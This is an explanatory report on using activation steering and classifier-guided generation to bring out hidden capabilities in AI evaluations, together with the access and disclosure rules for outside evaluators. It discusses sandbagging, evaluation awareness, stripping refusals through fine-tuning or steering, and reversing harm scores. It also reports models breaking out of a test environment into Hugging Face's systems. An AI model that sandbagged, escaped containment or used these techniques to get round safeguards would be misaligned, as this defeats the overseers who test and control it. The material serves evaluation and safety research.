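Controls can help evaluators work out why a steered model's score changed.

| Control | What the evaluator compares | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | The original model with the same prompts, scorer and number of attempts | A gain that comes from extra attempts or generous scoring |
| Random direction | Steering of the same strength, with the same tuning, along an arbitrary direction | A gain that almost any disturbance would produce |
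| Harmless direction | A direction derived in the same way from a harmless version of the task | A change caused by the procedure and not by the property |
| Unrelated tasks | The model's ordinary skills before and after steering | A low score caused by damage to the model |
| Independent grading | The classifier's verdicts and those of a different kind of check | Outputs that exploit the classifier's errors |

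In Cao and colleagues' study, harmless directions derived from secure code did not cause a comparable rise in misbehaviour, so the content of the training examples mattered and not just the act of steering.

Results from random directions are harder to interpret. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments with fixed-strength steering, random directions gave average accuracies of 23% to 36% across the four models, compared with 51% to 74% for directions that represented the intended concept. When the method learned from examples how strongly to steer in each context, random directions did about as well as concept directions on six of the eleven tasks. On MMLU, for example, random directions raised average accuracy by about 56 points, compared with 57 for concept directions. Learning the strength apparently produced most of the improvement on those tasks, so a fair control has to tune the random direction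 in the same way.

If a random direction works as well as the chosen one, the model may still have the capability, because it did produce correct answers. But there is then no basis for claiming that the chosen direction revealed a particular mechanism, such as sandbagging. Le and colleagues' grafting passed this test, but Nguyen and colleagues' steering against evaluation awareness did not, because an unrelated feature worked nearly as well.

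Independent grading requires more than adding judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of effectively independent votes among *k* judges is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*),

where *c* is the average correlation between their errors. In the main test, *c* was 0.391, so nine judges provided only about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

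The correlation may be different for dangerous tasks, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found types of request on which safety judges agreed almost unanimously and were often wrong. A different kind of check is more useful than another similar model. For instance, evaluators can run the code or ask experts to grade the outputs without telling them which came from the steered model.

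## What risks do these methods carry?

Property-guided generation can help an attacker find the same dangerous outputs that it helps an evaluator find. An evaluation that uses it can also leave dangerous material behind. For instance, Angell and colleagues describe the steered models they sample from as "unsafe versions" of the target model, and they have published their code. They worked with small open-weight models and a public set of harmful requests, so this probably added little danger. The same work on a leading model and a serious threat could leave behind a classifier that recognises dangerous outputs, a model altered to produce them and a collection of examples.

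### The same score can avoid harm or seek it

A developer who wants safer outputs can guide the model with the score φ(*s*) = 1 − *h*(*s*), where *h*(*s*) is 1 if the output *s* is harmful and 0 if it is not. Someone who wants harmful outputs can use φ(*s*) = *h*(*s*) without changing anything else in the formula for guided generation. Activation steering can be reversed in a similar way. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, reduce toxic text by steering a model at only some of its tokens. They acknowledge that steering in the opposite direction could make text more toxic, and that all activation steering shares this problem.

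The two uses require different levels of accuracy, though. A classifier that catches every harmful output but also flags 1% of the harmless ones works well as a filter, because it removes all the harm and only about 1% of the useful outputs. It is much less reliable as a guide for a search. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, only about 9% of the outputs the search finds are harmful, as in the earlier example. That is still about 90 times the original rate, so the classifier's value to an attacker depends on how easily the attacker can check the results.

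### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The best-known example of such a reversal comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company was invited to speak about misuse at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Its AI model proposes new molecules, normally rewarding predicted activity against a disease and penalising predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues reversed the toxicity score, and in less than six hours the model generated about 40,000 candidate molecules, including some known chemical weapons.

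The team described the experiment in a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They showed the details of their approach to the journal's reviewers but did not publish them. They also decided not to narrow down the list of molecules, and they didn't make or test any of them. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. The team noted that even if they erased the molecules, the knowledge of how to generate them again would remain.

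*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug discovery, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a design model, but did not show that the new molecules are toxic. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the search could find real hazards but gives little indication of how many of the unfamiliar candidates are dangerous. The model predicted that many would be more toxic than known weapons, but a search for high scores also favours molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates.

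Outside experts disagreed about the practical danger. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, pointed out that past weapons programmes often failed to put theoretical possibilities into practice. She thought restrictions could be premature until someone showed that the technology would help in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. Making and testing the molecules would be the most direct way to settle this, but it would create the very danger being debated. Evaluators who use guided generation to look for hazards have the same problem whenever their classifier only predicts harm.

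### Biological design models are not chatbots

Much of the concern about guided design now involves biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) defines biological AI models as those trained on large amounts of biological data, such as sequences and structures, instead of ordinary language. Some predict a protein's properties, while others design proteins to meet a stated requirement. Many design tools are meant to generate outputs with a chosen property, whereas a chatbot needs an extra step to do this.

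Unlike a chatbot, a model that works only with sequences or structures usually can't recognise a harmful request and refuse it, because it has no concept of the user's intentions. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that safety has to depend on controls outside the model, such as limits on access and checks on its outputs. The lack of refusals does simplify evaluation, because evaluators don't need a helpful-only version to tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to do a task. These models also have no obvious equivalent of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, though a chatbot operating one could sandbag.

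Grading is harder, however, because an expert who can find mistakes in a chatbot's advice may not be able to tell from reading a designed sequence whether it would work. Hanke and colleagues note that some evaluations would need laboratory tests with safe substitute organisms. The models also vary so much in design and purpose that a test for one may not suit another.

One advantage of purpose-built models is that their developers know what they are trying to build. Hanke and colleagues therefore propose reviewing risks and benefits before training. A review would take place if developers could reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern or planned to train it on sensitive data. Hanke and colleagues expect this to affect only a small fraction of models. Such reviews would work less well for chatbots, whose dangerous capabilities can emerge unintentionally, or for biological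 models with broad uses.

Few of these models have safeguards. Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 models in which fewer than 1.5% had any protection against misuse. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The assessment found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was.

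### How good are the hazard tests?

Reviews published in 2026 describe tests of biological models as immature. Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, write that researchers have no reliable way to compare the capabilities of such varied tools. Laboratory validation would help, but it takes considerable resources and many developers lack access to it. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper on screening DNA orders, says researchers know too little about where these models' predictions fail, partly because they lack ways to test the models on data unlike the training data.

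A high score may also reflect something other than a dangerous capability. Chan and colleagues warn that test questions can resemble a model's training data, and that models can solve some sequence-based tests using simple statistical patterns. They recommend checking whether models still perform well when testers control for these shortcuts. A low score is also inconclusive, because after training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, a model may fail the test while the information remains detectable in its activations.

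Refusal tests are a poor substitute. Chan and colleagues cite SPIKE-Bench, which found that chatbots' refusals were a poor guide to the predicted risk of the protein sequences they generated. A chatbot that declines alarming requests may still produce a worrying design when the request looks harmless.

Inadequate elicitation affects biological models too. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* describes a benchmark on which purpose-built tools generally outperformed broader biological models. But the researchers had not fine-tuned the broader models for the task, so the comparison may have understated their abilities. The 21 experts who contributed to the scan disagreed about whether current genomic models were revolutionary or disappointing.

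Testing a chatbot and a biological tool separately can also miss what they can do together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI agents could reduce the expertise people need to use such tools. An agent can choose a tool, operate it and interpret the results. The Forum lists developing reliable tests of these combinations as future work.

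A classifier that accurately recognised hazardous designs would help evaluators, but it would be equally useful for scoring designs in a harmful search. The poor quality of current hazard scores limits attackers as well as evaluators, so evaluators who improve a score need to protect it. Attackers could also use detailed test results to choose a model, and Aveggio and colleagues compare such results to a "blueprint" for malicious activity.

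### Do published methods add to the danger?

Eshraghi and colleagues argue that their method creates no new attacks on deployed black-box systems, because it needs the model's activations and a sparse autoencoder trained on them. People who have the weights can usually fine-tune the model instead. Angell and colleagues list fine-tuning and prompting as other ways to make an unsafe version of a model, and OpenAI showed in tests of gpt-oss that further training can remove refusals. The basic ideas of guided generation have also been public since at least 2019, so keeping one more variation secret may achieve little.

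This argument is a good one for activation steering, but it doesn't cover all guided generation. Anyone who can send prompts and score the replies can select the best of many outputs, and some methods search for effective prompts using only the model's text. However, such attacks are not new, and a company that sees thousands of suspicious requests can block the user. Simple persistence is already effective. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found in its second update that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time.

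Critics can also point out that people need skill, money and time as well as the weights. More people may be able to use a method that needs a few examples and no training. The size of this advantage is unclear, because fine-tuning can also take few resources. Greenblatt and colleagues often unlocked a password-locked model by fine-tuning it on a single good demonstration. AI agents could narrow the difference further by doing the technical work for either method.

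The argument that limited access reduces the risk is weakest for open-weight models, because anyone can get the weights. The 2025 update put these models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a method that only a few companies can apply to today's best model may soon be available to anyone with a similarly capable model. The same people will also be able to fine-tune that model, so open weights increase the overall danger more clearly than they increase the share that comes from guided generation.

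How much danger these methods add probably depends on what is stopping the attacker. Several methods already get past a model's refusals, and steering is one more. Guidance could add more when the attacker lacks skill, but only with a classifier that can detect progress, which a novice is unlikely to have. A well-equipped group of experts might have one, so the method could extend what capable attackers can do without giving many new people access to dangerous capabilities.

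### What evidence would decide it?

Chan and colleagues call the added risk an open question, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reports substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases biological and chemical risks overall. Existing trials mostly compare people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2024 OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a slight, statistically insignificant benefit. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The results may differ because of newer models, different tasks or both, and neither study tested guided generation.

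A more useful trial would give every participant the same open-weight model, computing budget and harmless task with a checkable result. Some would use only prompting and fine-tuning, and others would also have guided generation. If guidance didn't improve results, that would support the steering researchers' reply. If it let novices do what previously took an expert, the critics would be right about wider access. If only experts improved, the main concern would be more capable attackers rather than more attackers. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by expertise, which would help distinguish these outcomes.

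The trial would have to be fairly large. If 20% of participants succeeded with existing methods and 30% with guidance, researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small study that found no significant effect would be weak evidence of safety. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial as models and agents improved. Success on a computer task would not show that anyone could carry out the physical work.

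### Safeguards and their scientific cost

Evaluators can reduce the risk by limiting what they produce or who sees it, but either choice makes the results harder to check.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What becomes harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless stand-in tasks | No dangerous outputs exist to leak | Whether the results apply to the real danger |
| Secure facilities | Outputs, classifiers and altered models | Whether outsiders get the same results |
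| Totals without outputs | Examples that an attacker could use | Whether the outputs were graded correctly |
| Staged disclosure | Details that defenders need time to act on | The findings, until the delay ends |
| Managed access | Details that only approved people can see | Whether people without approval would agree |

**Harmless stand-ins** are the easiest to study openly, because researchers can publish the tasks, the scores and the outputs. However, a model's performance on a stand-in may not show how well it would do the real task. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private biological tests that cover either dangerous work directly or "intentional proxies" for it, and cautions that the tests don't cover every relevant capability. Stand-ins are especially poor at detecting selective sandbagging, because a model that deliberately underperforms only on dangerous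 tasks would still do well on the harmless ones.

**Secure facilities** let evaluators study the real task, but containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders also have to trust the people inside. Chan and colleagues describe a partial solution, the *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that would let a company prove that a particular model achieved a stated result without revealing its weights. The proof would not show that the test was a good one or that the model lacks a capability. Producing one for a large biological model would also take a great deal of computing.

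With **totals without outputs**, readers learn how often a model succeeded but can't see what it produced. Aveggio and colleagues recommend publishing general performance figures and restricting sensitive results to approved people. These figures can be badly misleading if the classifier is wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found so many false positives because people read the answers that a judge had called harmful, and a published total would have hidden those errors. Independent experts could grade a random sample in private and publish the error rate. If they found 20 errors among 200 outputs, the true rate would probably be between about 6% and 15%.

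Researchers can publish some outputs and withhold others. Eshraghi and colleagues printed some offensive outputs, including failures, so that readers could judge their method. They left out slurs aimed at particular groups because the scientific value did not justify the harm. Evaluators could apply the same reasoning to dangerous capabilities, although one working example could do much more harm.

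**Staged disclosure** gives defenders time to act first. AI researchers borrowed much of the idea from computer security. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes the release of Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to generate disinformation in order to study the threat. The team published its code, but for several months other researchers had to request the larger versions.

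A more recent case shows how a delay can help in biology. Researchers found that AI design tools could produce protein variants that DNA suppliers' screening software missed. They disclosed the weakness responsibly, and Chan and colleagues report that revised software detected such variants much better. Hanke and colleagues report that the variants were not active enough in laboratory tests, so they were less dangerous than a computer prediction alone might have suggested.

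Some biological problems cannot be fixed quickly. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that a delay should end when defenders have completed a stated task, such as an audit or a screening update, rather than after a fixed number of days. They want developers to publish the reason for the delay, the evidence needed to end it and a summary of what changed. Without these conditions, a company could use safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing results or keep rivals out.

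**Managed access** lets approved researchers see what the public can't. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, proposes stricter access for riskier tools and ways to verify users. In *Know Your Scientist* (2026), Feldman, Feldman and Anton propose that research institutions vouch for their members, as part of a system modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. They prefer checking users to filtering content because nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological design will do. Urbina and his colleagues made similar suggestions in 2022, including waiting lists and controlled interfaces.

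Secrecy can greatly limit outside checking. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle biological tasks, restricts access to its full set of 107 evaluations and publishes only two paired examples. Readers can see the format but can't judge whether the other tasks are realistic or fairly graded. Keeping the questions private also has a scientific benefit, because they are less likely to end up in a model's training data.

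If only the developer's partners can examine a finding, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. Trump and colleagues recommend also giving access to independent auditors, public-health agencies and institutions in other countries. An evaluator could publish a guided method with its results on harmless tasks, and share the hazard classifier and dangerous outputs only with such a group. Anyone could then test whether the method works, and qualified outsiders could check its most important findings.

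Managed access offers less protection once a developer releases a model's weights. Chan and colleagues point out that the developer can then no longer monitor the model's use, withdraw access or screen its outputs. Evaluators can still restrict their own classifiers and results, but they can't stop other people from running a similar search on the same model.

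## Who can use these methods, and what do the rules require?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use every kind of guided generation on it. An outside evaluator testing a closed model can use only the methods the company allows, which may not include those with the best results.

### Which access each method needs

| What the evaluator can do | Guided methods this makes possible |
|---|---|
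| Read finished outputs | Rejection sampling, best-of-*K*, searching for prompts |
| Resume a partial output | Weighted ensemble and the simplest form of sequential Monte Carlo |
| See token probabilities and choose tokens | FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts, BLOOM-WILT |
| Change activations | PPLM, steering vectors, grafting; with token probabilities, importance sampling from a steered model |
| Train the model on a score of the evaluator's choosing | Reinforcement learning toward the property |

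The methods in the second row don't need token probabilities if a separate model scores the text, but the service has to let the evaluator resume a reply from the middle. Hidden reasoning is also an obstacle, because an evaluator can't score or resume text that the company doesn't show.

Charnock and colleagues list viewing token probabilities and changing the sampling procedure as separate permissions. An evaluator with only the first could choose each token on their own computer and send the extended text back to the model, but a 1,000-token answer would then take about 1,000 requests. If the service reports only the most likely tokens, the evaluator can't raise the probability of a token missing from the list. DExperts worked on GPT-3 despite such a limit, but a hidden capability may depend on very low-probability tokens.

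Fine-tuning access also has levels. Charnock and colleagues treat training with the evaluator's own objective as deeper access than training on the evaluator's examples, so a company could allow ordinary fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning toward a property.

An evaluator with text-only access can't use grafting or any other activation steering, and can't fine-tune the model on a correct demonstration, which was the best detection method in the auditing game. The evaluator can still select from finished outputs, but this is expensive when successes are rare. If one in 10,000 attempts succeeds, the evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. At $10 each, roughly what AISI paid for its longest cyber attempts, one task would cost $300,000. Searching for better prompts could reduce the cost, but only if some prompt makes success much more common.

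A company can allow the other methods through an interface while keeping the model on its own servers. Token probabilities can still reveal details of a model's design, and activations and gradients may help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with technical and legal safeguards.

Evaluators also need time to train a classifier, find a steering direction and run the controls. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That might be enough time to apply an existing method to a familiar task, but probably not to build and check a new classifier.

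### What outside evaluators have in late 2026

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Access has widened this year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

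The Hugging Face incident added to the pressure to give outside evaluators more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

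Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

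Those descriptions don't show whether METR can read activations, use the weights or fine-tune a model. Employees of an AI company don't necessarily have these permissions. METR's published work at Anthropic doesn't show whether METR has them either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). None of this required them to steer or train a model.

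OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the assessors' announcements with the OpenAI terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will study | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Selected released and unreleased models and training checkpoints (versions saved during training), with tools and computing power for its own tests |
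| Goodfire | How training is shaping a model | Analysis of model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | Sampling from checkpoints, records of training and tests, and its own elicitation experiments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with raw reasoning |

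Only Goodfire's terms include model internals. Analysing internals requires reading activations, but it is unclear from the terms whether Goodfire can also change them. The terms for METR and Apollo Research describe sampling and testing, not fine-tuning. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does not list access to activations or fine-tuning among Transluce's permissions. Transluce can run some of its own tools and ask for more access, and it will publicly report which requests OpenAI declines.

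The deepest access doesn't necessarily go to the people testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI describes the first assessments as focused on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so none of the four has the job of looking for a hidden ability to attack networks or design weapons. METR, for example, will run elicitation experiments to look for misaligned behaviour, and GovAI's recommendations similarly focus on agent monitoring, agent security controls and alignment. OpenAI has used other outside teams to test capabilities, including offensive cybersecurity and laboratory planning for GPT-5, and has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4.

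Critics also object that OpenAI's programme is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". It has six weeks, starting in early December, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

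An evaluator with enough access may still be unable to publish its findings. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions, and METR had the right to say so. Such limits would be a particular problem for guided generation, because readers need to know about the classifier and the controls to judge whether a result is real. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

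### What developers report doing themselves

Developers have full access to their own models, so they could use any of these methods before release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared the elicitation that eight companies reported for models available in late 2025.

| Company and model | Elicitation the company reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More computing power per attempt, scaffolds, tools, prompts revised after failures, and helpful-only versions for weapons-related tests |
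| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts (12 per hacking challenge), tools, scaffolds, prompting, and custom training such as helpful-only versions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools, revised prompts, and 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned |

None of these entries includes activation steering or a classifier that guides the choice of tokens. The repeated attempts are a simple way to select outputs, using the test itself to score them, but they are a weak way to find rare successes. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts on average, 12 attempts have about an 11% chance of including a success, and 50 attempts have about a 39% chance.

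The comparison records only what companies disclosed, and it is a year old. "None mentioned" could mean that a company did no special elicitation or that it did some but didn't describe it. The Future of Life Institute notes that even OpenAI's system card doesn't specify which tests used which techniques, so readers can't tell whether a low score came from a helpful-only version of the model or one that might have refused.

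Some developers have gone further in particular cases. OpenAI gave gpt-oss task-specific training in biology and cybersecurity before releasing its weights. Anthropic has used steering, a form of guided generation, against evaluation awareness, but its aim was to see how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, not to raise the model's score on a dangerous task.

### What the European Code requires

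The most detailed rules on elicitation are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code or in another way. The European Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

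According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the Code must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". These methods should minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both what misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. The examples are adjusting computing power and rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Best-of-*K* sampling arguably falls under computing power, but the list doesn't include activation steering or any other kind of guided generation.

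The Code's definitions are broad enough to include property-guided generation. Elicitation includes "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" so that testers can measure the full range of capabilities the model is likely to attain. Deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", so the duty to minimise deception covers sandbagging. The Code also counts versions with few or no safety measures as part of the model, which supports testing helpful-only versions.

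Whether a company *has to* use guided generation depends mainly on two parts of the elicitation requirement.

The first duty is to test a model with the methods that potential misusers could use. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, attackers will be able to steer and fine-tune it, so testing it only with prompts would be hard to defend. For a closed model, a company could argue that users are unlikely to obtain an output that appears only under steering, but this argument is much weaker if the worry is that the model is sandbagging.

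The second is the phrase "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Grafting matched fine-tuning on most password-locked models, but it needed a recording of honest behaviour that an evaluator may not have. On present evidence, a company could reasonably choose fine-tuning, which is on the list of examples, and leave steering out. If steering later outperformed fine-tuning in blinded tests, that choice would be harder to justify, even if the Code's wording stayed the same.

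The Code is more specific about access for outsiders. According to a companion summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is already proven to be comparably safe or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Companies must also give them adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, the scores behind token probabilities, and versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. This access would support most of the guided methods in the first table, though the Code doesn't name them.

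The Code gives companies a lot of room to interpret "appropriate" measures, which it defines as those that are suitable and necessary, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, respectively. On their reading, text-only access may be appropriate for a minor update or a low-risk model, while white-box access might suit a model with a step change in capabilities. They also report that the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long as evaluators had with the two Claude models.

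*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different scale, with four levels based on how much confidence an audit can provide. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. The paper argues that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Access to model internals would depend on the scope of the audit, so the case for access would be stronger when auditing a company's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability than when auditing its security procedures.

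### What American companies have promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic says the relevant pledge is to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Besides METR, it is working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

As worded, the pledge concerns who checks the companies and doesn't set a standard for elicitation. An auditor who had text-only access, or who examined only a company's procedures, could apparently satisfy it. OpenAI presents its four assessments as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, even though the assessments fall short of Altman's earlier promise.

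California has its own frontier AI law, SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample of the document in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks. It draws on SB 53 but relies mainly on the European Code. An American company that adopts the Code would have to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which the White House pledge, as Anthropic describes it, does not require.
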